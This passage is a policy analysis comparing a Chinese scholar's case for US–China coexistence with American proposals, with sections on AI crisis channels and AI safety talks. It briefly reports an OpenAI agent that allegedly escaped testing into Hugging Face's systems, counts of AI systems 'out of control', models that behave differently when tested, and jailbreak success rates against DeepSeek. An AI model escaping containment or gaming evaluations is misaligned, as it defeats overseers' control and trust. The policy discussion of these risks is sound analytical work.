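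Shared definitions would help before anyone made a call. If both governments had agreed that interference with a port counts as a serious incident, the Americans would know they had to report it, and how quickly. Xiao suggests that the two countries identify categories of infrastructure that deserve special protection, and ports would be an obvious candidate. The Chinese side seems to want this kind of detail. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that draws on people close to the Chinese negotiators, the governments still have to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon, and what follows if one side fails to report.

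Da's comparison with flood warnings fits this problem well. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. If officials reported every such case, their counterparts would soon stop paying attention, but if they waited until they were sure of a disaster, the warning would come too late. The two governments may also disagree about who sets the threshold for a warning. According to Huxiu, China does not want the United States to decide alone what counts as a serious threat to national security.

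A named American contact would save the first few hours, because the Chinese official would know whom to call. The contact would have to be reachable at night, know which company to call next, and understand enough about AI to ask it the right questions. Xiao prefers to start with contact points in particular agencies, which are easier to set up than a formal hotline and could grow into one.

The contact could then offer an early explanation, which would be worth much more if the Chinese could check it. Suppose the American official names the company, passes on the agent's instructions and says the company will shut the agent down at two o'clock. If the interference stops at two, the Chinese have some evidence that the official has identified the right program. They would also want the agent's records, because an attacker could stop on schedule too. An apology alone might not be enough, since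 private Chinese expressions of regret did not save Blinken's trip during the balloon incident.

Mutual restraint would give the explanation time to work. For an agreed period, perhaps two days, China would not hack back or punish American companies. The United States would keep the agent switched off, preserve the evidence and avoid using the confusion at the port to gather intelligence. This resembles the exchange Da proposes over Taiwan. Restraint may be the hardest part to keep to, since everyone can see the queue of ships while the explanation may be confidential.

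If the agent is Chinese and the port American, the weak point is on the Chinese side. A Chinese contact who had to wait for the leadership to settle on a response, as Freeman and McFarland describe, would be no help in the first hours. The leadership could avoid this delay by giving a technical agency standing permission to share facts about an incident, such as which company runs the agent and whether it is still active, while keeping decisions about blame and compensation for itself.

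### Does AI fit the methods of military crisis management?

Speed is an obvious difference. An agent can do its damage before anyone picks up a telephone, so a channel would seldom prevent the first harm. It could still help prevent retaliation if people decide whether to retaliate and take some time over the decision. Xiao expects them to have little time or information, so she wants the contacts in place beforehand. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise urges the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need it.

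Attribution is a harder problem. A warship flies a flag, but tracing an attack to a server in California shows only where the software ran. Identifying the model may help even less, because some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them anywhere. Xiao describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. She treats this as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails. The evidence seems weaker than she suggests, since the model was openly available and nobody in Beijing had to agree to its use.

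The case does show that a government may have to ask a company what has happened, whereas a navy can order its own ship to turn back. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the power to manage a crisis. She wants regular links between officials and technical experts. Until those exist, a contact point may have little to tell the other side.

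Criminals and terrorists make attribution even harder, but they may also make cooperation easier. Xiao considers misuse by such groups the most promising subject for early talks. Neither government has to admit to anything when the group responsible threatens both, although this would change if one accused the other of sheltering it.

The seatbelt argument against military guardrails is much weaker for AI, because an AI incident channel would not protect any American activity comparable to the patrols that China wants to stop. This time, some of the reluctance has come from Washington. Trump agreed to the channel in September but said he did not want to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

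Participants in safety talks can also give away secrets. To explain how an agent broke into a port, a company might have to describe a flaw that others could still exploit, and officials who compare tests of dangerous abilities may reveal what their own models can do. In the same interview where he praised the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Officials who share that view will be careful about what they disclose in the talks.

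In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests "selective sharing", in which the governments begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that technical exchanges can improve safety without binding either side, for example on how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data it would require, and prefers standards and guidelines.

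Chan's approach is sensible for a first meeting, but it would do little to help the port. Public information is safe to share because the other side can already get it, but the Chinese engineers would need facts that only the American company had. Selective sharing could still build the working relationships that make a more sensitive call possible later.

The deepest difficulty for Da's argument is that coexistence depends on both countries believing that neither can win quickly, and AI is the field in which that belief is most open to doubt. Xiao observes that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many policy discussions in Washington. By Da's reasoning, China's progress in AI should help persuade Americans to accept coexistence. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in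 October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year.

The early American response has not followed his prediction. Xiao reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models by training on their output. Xiao also reports that Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Americans may need longer to adjust, as they did with tariffs, but in the tariff dispute China could hurt the American economy in return. A country slightly behind in AI has no comparable way to prove that its rival will never widen its lead.

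## How does he differ from Americans who want managed competition?

Like Da, many Americans want the two countries to keep their rivalry short of war without trying to end it. He disagrees with them mostly about which country would set the terms of coexistence, and whether Washington can keep restricting Chinese technology in the meantime.

### Three American proposals

The best-known proposal is *Competition Without Catastrophe* (Campbell and Sullivan, 2019). Campbell and Sullivan argued that Washington should stop hoping to transform China, whether by engagement or by pressure, and seek "clear-eyed coexistence on terms favorable to U.S. interests and values". They rejected containment because they did not expect the Chinese state to collapse. They also rejected a grand bargain that would concede China a sphere of influence in Asia, since China would probably break it as it grew stronger.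 Both men later shaped Biden's China policy, Campbell as his Indo-Pacific coordinator and Sullivan as his national security adviser.

Under their plan the United States would accept that it could hardly restore military primacy in the western Pacific. It would deter China with cheaper weapons, such as underwater drones, rather than more aircraft carriers. The two militaries would agree on rules at least as detailed as the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set out how warships should behave near each other. Market democracies would write new trade rules and give China equal access only if it met them. Washington would compete first and offer cooperation second, and it would not make concessions elsewhere in return for Chinese help on problems such as climate change.

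Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025), in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, a study for the research organisation RAND, set a lower goal. They thought a comprehensive plan for coexistence was out of reach for now, so they looked for limited steps that might hold for five to seven years. They proposed that Washington say openly that it does not seek absolute victory and that it accepts the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. Each country would accept the other's nuclear deterrent and give up technologies that threaten it. The two would also negotiate limits on cyber operations and repair their crisis links. The study treats these steps and deterrence as two halves of one strategy.

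RAND lists the study as "withdrawn for further review", so it cannot be taken as RAND's current position. According to The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy*, RAND withdrew it within a couple of days of publication. RAND's general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, says only that RAND withdraws work in very rare cases, to uphold its research standards or for other reasons. It isn't clear from the withdrawal which of the study's proposals, if any, RAND found fault with, and they are still worth comparing with Da's.

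In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) comes closest to Da's position. Swaine, a China specialist who has worked at the Quincy Institute in Washington, thinks strategic competition has become an end in itself. American officials, he argues, measure success by deployments, alliances and export controls, and never say what relationship these should produce. He would adopt "constructive strategic stability", the formula Trump accepted in May, and put it into practice in a fixed order: political assurances, then restraint that each side can verify, then lasting agreements. He notes that the Pentagon, in its 2026 strategy, promises a "decent peace" with China but also calls for a "favorable" balance of power, which in his view still means containment by superior force.

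| | Outcome sought | Cause of the decline | What Washington gives up | What Beijing gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da | A cool but not hostile relationship | The old model of globalisation failed | Some patrols; its present wording on Taiwan | Some exercises near Taiwan; its certainty that America wants to stop its rise |
| Campbell and Sullivan | Coexistence on terms that favour America | Engagement did not change China, which exploited open markets | Military primacy; hopes of transforming China | Hopes of pushing American forces out; unfair trade practices |
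| Mazarr and colleagues | Limited stability inside an intense rivalry | Conflicting interests, mistrust and Chinese aggression | Talk of total victory; threats to China's nuclear deterrent | Threats to America's deterrent; force over Taiwan except in extreme cases |
| Swaine | Competition within agreed bounds | Worst-case thinking on both sides | The pursuit of superior power | Matching, verifiable restraint |

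Da's diagnosis of the rivalry is gentler than most American ones. He wrote in 2025 that China, by rising on a model unlike Western liberalism, had stretched the liberal order "to its breaking point", while the United States had failed to deal with the damage globalisation did to its society. Swaine is also reluctant to assign guilt. In an interview with China-US Focus, he asked both countries to drop "the one-sided blame game".

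Da's list of concessions is less even-handed than his diagnosis, because he asks Beijing for little beyond restraint over Taiwan. Mazarr and colleagues include a Chinese concession that he leaves out, suggesting that Washington might eventually negotiate over some patrols if China retreated from its most sweeping historical claims in the South China Sea. At first, they would only have the Americans publicise certain patrols less. On Taiwan, they would have Washington say that it does not support independence and does not oppose peaceful unification. Da wants Washington to go one step further and formally oppose independence.

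He differs most from Campbell and Sullivan on alliances. They thought any American strategy had to start with allies. Da describes the Biden years, when the two men were in office, as "the West versus China", the same attempt to hold China back as in Trump's first term, with more countries taking part. Campbell and Sullivan had presented their plan as a middle course between containment and surrender, but Da says Chinese strategists saw unyielding competition that left no room for compromise.

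### Should limits or assurances come first?

Campbell and Sullivan wanted the United States and China to agree on limits to military behaviour without waiting for political trust. They also wanted the two militaries to keep talking whatever their governments were quarrelling about. This makes sense, because navies need rules for passing safely even more when they distrust each other.

In the 2010s, Swaine helped run a crisis simulation in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to show restraint. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit. Swaine concludes that suspicion can make a reassuring act look like a threat. A working communication channel might have let the Americans explain the move, but the explanation would have helped only if the Chinese team believed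 it.

The Cold War gives some support to both views. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, without having settled any of their main disputes. But they agreed to the practical limits in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Campbell and Sullivan's model, at the Moscow summit of May 1972, in the same week that they gave each other political assurances in a declaration of basic principles for their relations.

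Da's approach depends on the subject. He supported military dialogue in 2023 although he expected the American patrols to continue, which puts him close to Campbell and Sullivan. Over Taiwan he is closer to Swaine, with Washington first changing its stated position and Beijing then cutting its exercises "in response". Mazarr and colleagues also treat Taiwan as a political problem in which assurances may have to come first. Treating the two subjects differently seems right, because a rule against dangerous flying protects pilots whatever their governments intend, while China's exercises around Taiwan are partly a reaction to what Beijing thinks Washington intends.

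### Can Washington restrict chips and still want stability?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. An American can support both these controls and crisis hotlines because they address different dangers. Hotlines make it less likely that an accident will lead to war, and chip controls limit what the Chinese military can build. Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union for decades while Washington kept its hotline to Moscow.

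Campbell and Sullivan made this case in 2019, with conditions. They would restrict only technologies critical to national security and human rights, leave other trade alone, and consult companies and other governments first. They warned that if Washington went too far, it could drive other countries towards China and cut America off from foreign talent. As a cautionary example, they cited the first Trump administration's campaign, waged largely alone, against 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

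Da counts the chip controls among the "significant restrictions on China's development" and sees them as part of an effort to contain China or slow its rise. If he is right about the motive, a new control is real evidence of American intentions, not a misunderstanding that a hotline could correct. Yet he does not ask for a return to free trade in technology, because he expects that neither country will freely depend on the other's technology again. In November 2026 he told Yicai Global that "unconditional interdependence has problems as well".

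Da and the more careful American supporters of controls both accept some separation but disagree about its purpose. A country can protect its own security while letting the other catch up, but not if it aims to slow the other down. These aims are very hard to tell apart with chips, because the same processor can train a model for a weapons laboratory or for a shopping site. An American official who blocks a sale because of the laboratory also hurts the shopping site, and a Chinese official cannot see which one was the target.

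Da's 2023 complaint about a fence that kept moving suggests a partial remedy, though he has not proposed it in this form. Beijing could more easily accept a short list of restricted technologies with stated military reasons than a list that grows whenever a Chinese company catches up. But American officials would have trouble keeping the short list fixed, since a chip that only a weapons laboratory needs this year may be in ordinary servers a few years later.

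He also argues that the controls have failed, since China has kept making technological breakthroughs. But he does not consider how far China would have got without them, and an American who only wanted to keep a lead would count a delay of a few years as a success.

Trump has complicated the argument by bargaining over the controls. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* finds that his administration no longer treats them as non-negotiable requirements of national security. Henrietta Levin, writing in Foreign Affairs, says Washington agreed to forgo new export controls aimed at Chinese entities. For Da this is progress, because the controls have expanded less. The bargaining also weakens the American claim that the controls were a narrow security measure, since governments do not usually trade away what they consider essential to their defence.

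### AI safety alongside competition

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer separate rivalry from safety much as Da does. They want the two countries to compete fiercely over AI while cooperating against its most extreme risks, such as engineered pathogens and autonomous cyberattacks on power grids. As a rule, they think governments should share how they look for dangers but withhold most of what they find.

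Experts would discuss, for instance, how to organise red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses, without revealing which attacks work. They could compare how to run laboratory studies that use harmless substitutes to measure whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds. They could also discuss safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use. They would not discuss anything that required access to a model's inner workings, because that might help a rival build better systems.

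Knight and Singer think China has more catching up to do. They cite American government tests in which DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time when testers used standard methods of getting round safety controls, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems. The DeepSeek model they name dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed. They also see Chinese institutions broadening their work beyond political censorship. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for dangers including biological misuse and deception.

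Knight and Singer write that Washington sent technical experts to the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. The Chinese delegation evidently did not regard controls and safety talks as separate matters, as Americans may. Knight and Singer would bring in experts close to government but outside it, including researchers at Da's university, and use Britain as a go-between when relations are bad. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, adds that the two countries can cooperate without trust, but warns that technology may soon make their rules obsolete if they stick to what they can agree on today.

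Da said more about AI in the November interview than in his earlier essays. He called it "the most important issue between China and the US" and the rivalry over it "almost a zero-sum game" that left little room for negotiation. But he thought both countries had an interest in keeping AI from becoming uncontrollable and in stopping its malicious use by companies, terrorists or individuals. He expected future negotiations to focus on these problems.

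Da therefore divides the subject in the same place as Knight and Singer. The two Americans also say what experts should test and what they should keep secret, while Da offered no such measures in the interview. He also did not say whether Beijing should keep chip controls out of the safety talks. Knight and Singer's plan will not survive the next trade dispute unless Beijing does so.

Da's "zero-sum" remark is hard to reconcile with the warnings that he and his deputy, Xiao Qian, have given against securitization. If every Chinese advance in AI is an American loss, Washington has a good reason to keep tightening the controls Da objects to. Knight and Singer avoid this difficulty because their plan doesn't require either country to stop worrying about falling behind.

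### American objections to the new formula

Robert Daly, who directs a programme on China and the United States at the University of Maryland, is willing to live with China but objects to the terms. In ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* (2026), he argues that Xi had secured the agenda he wanted for the May summit before Trump landed. Trump would not press Xi on human rights, cyberattacks, support for Russia or Taiwan, and in return Xi would offer "pageantry, purchases, and platitudes". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* finds the same imbalance in the wording, which it interprets as making stability depend on the United States not interfering in what China considers its internal affairs, so most of the restraint falls to Washington. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that a leading Chinese think tank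 described the calm as won by China through struggle, on terms favourable to itself.

Da replied in September to sceptics who had dismissed the formula as "empty words" that the two governments rarely agree on a definition of their relationship. That doesn't answer Daly's complaint that they agreed on Xi's definition. Da answers it better in his 2025 essay, where he asks Beijing to reconsider whether the United States is really determined to thwart China, but nothing in the formula obliges Beijing to do so. Swaine would keep the formula and attach specific duties to it for both countries, and he notes that neither government has yet published such a plan.

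Other critics think Washington is giving up useful pressure. Levin recalls that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used export controls in response to the Chinese military's use of American technology, Beijing's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, and abuses in Xinjiang. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* asks whether China could use America's "time-out" from competition to overtake the United States. Jonathan Czin, in *The False Promise of U.S.-China Stability* (2026), calls the present calm a stalemate in which Beijing gains time and relief from pressure, while giving up as little as it can, to "fortify itself for the next round". He also blames Washington for spending its share of the time on a war in the Middle East.

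Da would not deny that China is using the time to grow stronger. Hass also thinks Beijing cares more about its long-term position than about breakthroughs with Trump. Da thinks China's growing strength will bring Americans to accept coexistence, while Czin sees the same build-up as preparation for another fight. Both could easily be true, since the strength that discourages Washington from starting a new contest would also help China in one.

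Da also replies that pressure has done the United States a great deal of harm and achieved little. In the November interview he said that cutting ties in high technology can be "self-defeating" for America. This is a fair answer to people who want maximum pressure, but it is weaker against Campbell and Sullivan, who wanted selective pressure and warned similarly about overreach.

It is still unclear whether the calm will outlast Trump. *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* (Seth, 2026) reported resistance in Congress and within the administration less than a month after the Beijing summit. *The K-Shaped U.S.-China Relationship* (Gewirtz, 2026) describes both the truce and the rivalry as real. While officials planned a state dinner for Xi, American regulators moved to ban Chinese drones and robots, and other officials accused a Chinese state shipping company of collecting intelligence.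 A successor may also have little to preserve. Semafor quotes Morgan Stanley's former chief economist as saying that past summits "generally produced little of great substance".

Da answers that the need for stability is structural and that relations have recovered under presidents of both parties. He told Yicai that mainstream American opinion now accepts that the two economies cannot fully separate and do not need to. By then the Democrats had won back both houses of Congress, and some of them may be open to his view. The Atlantic's *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* reports that Jessica Chen Weiss, who served in Biden's State Department and broke with his administration over its hawkishness, wants to abandon strategic competition. The magazine objects that she overlooks Chinese conduct that threatens American livelihoods, such as the subsidies Beijing uses to dominate advanced industries.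 The Democrats who last ran China policy were also closer to Campbell and Sullivan than to Weiss, and their version of coexistence included the chip controls and alliances that Da counts as part of the hostility.
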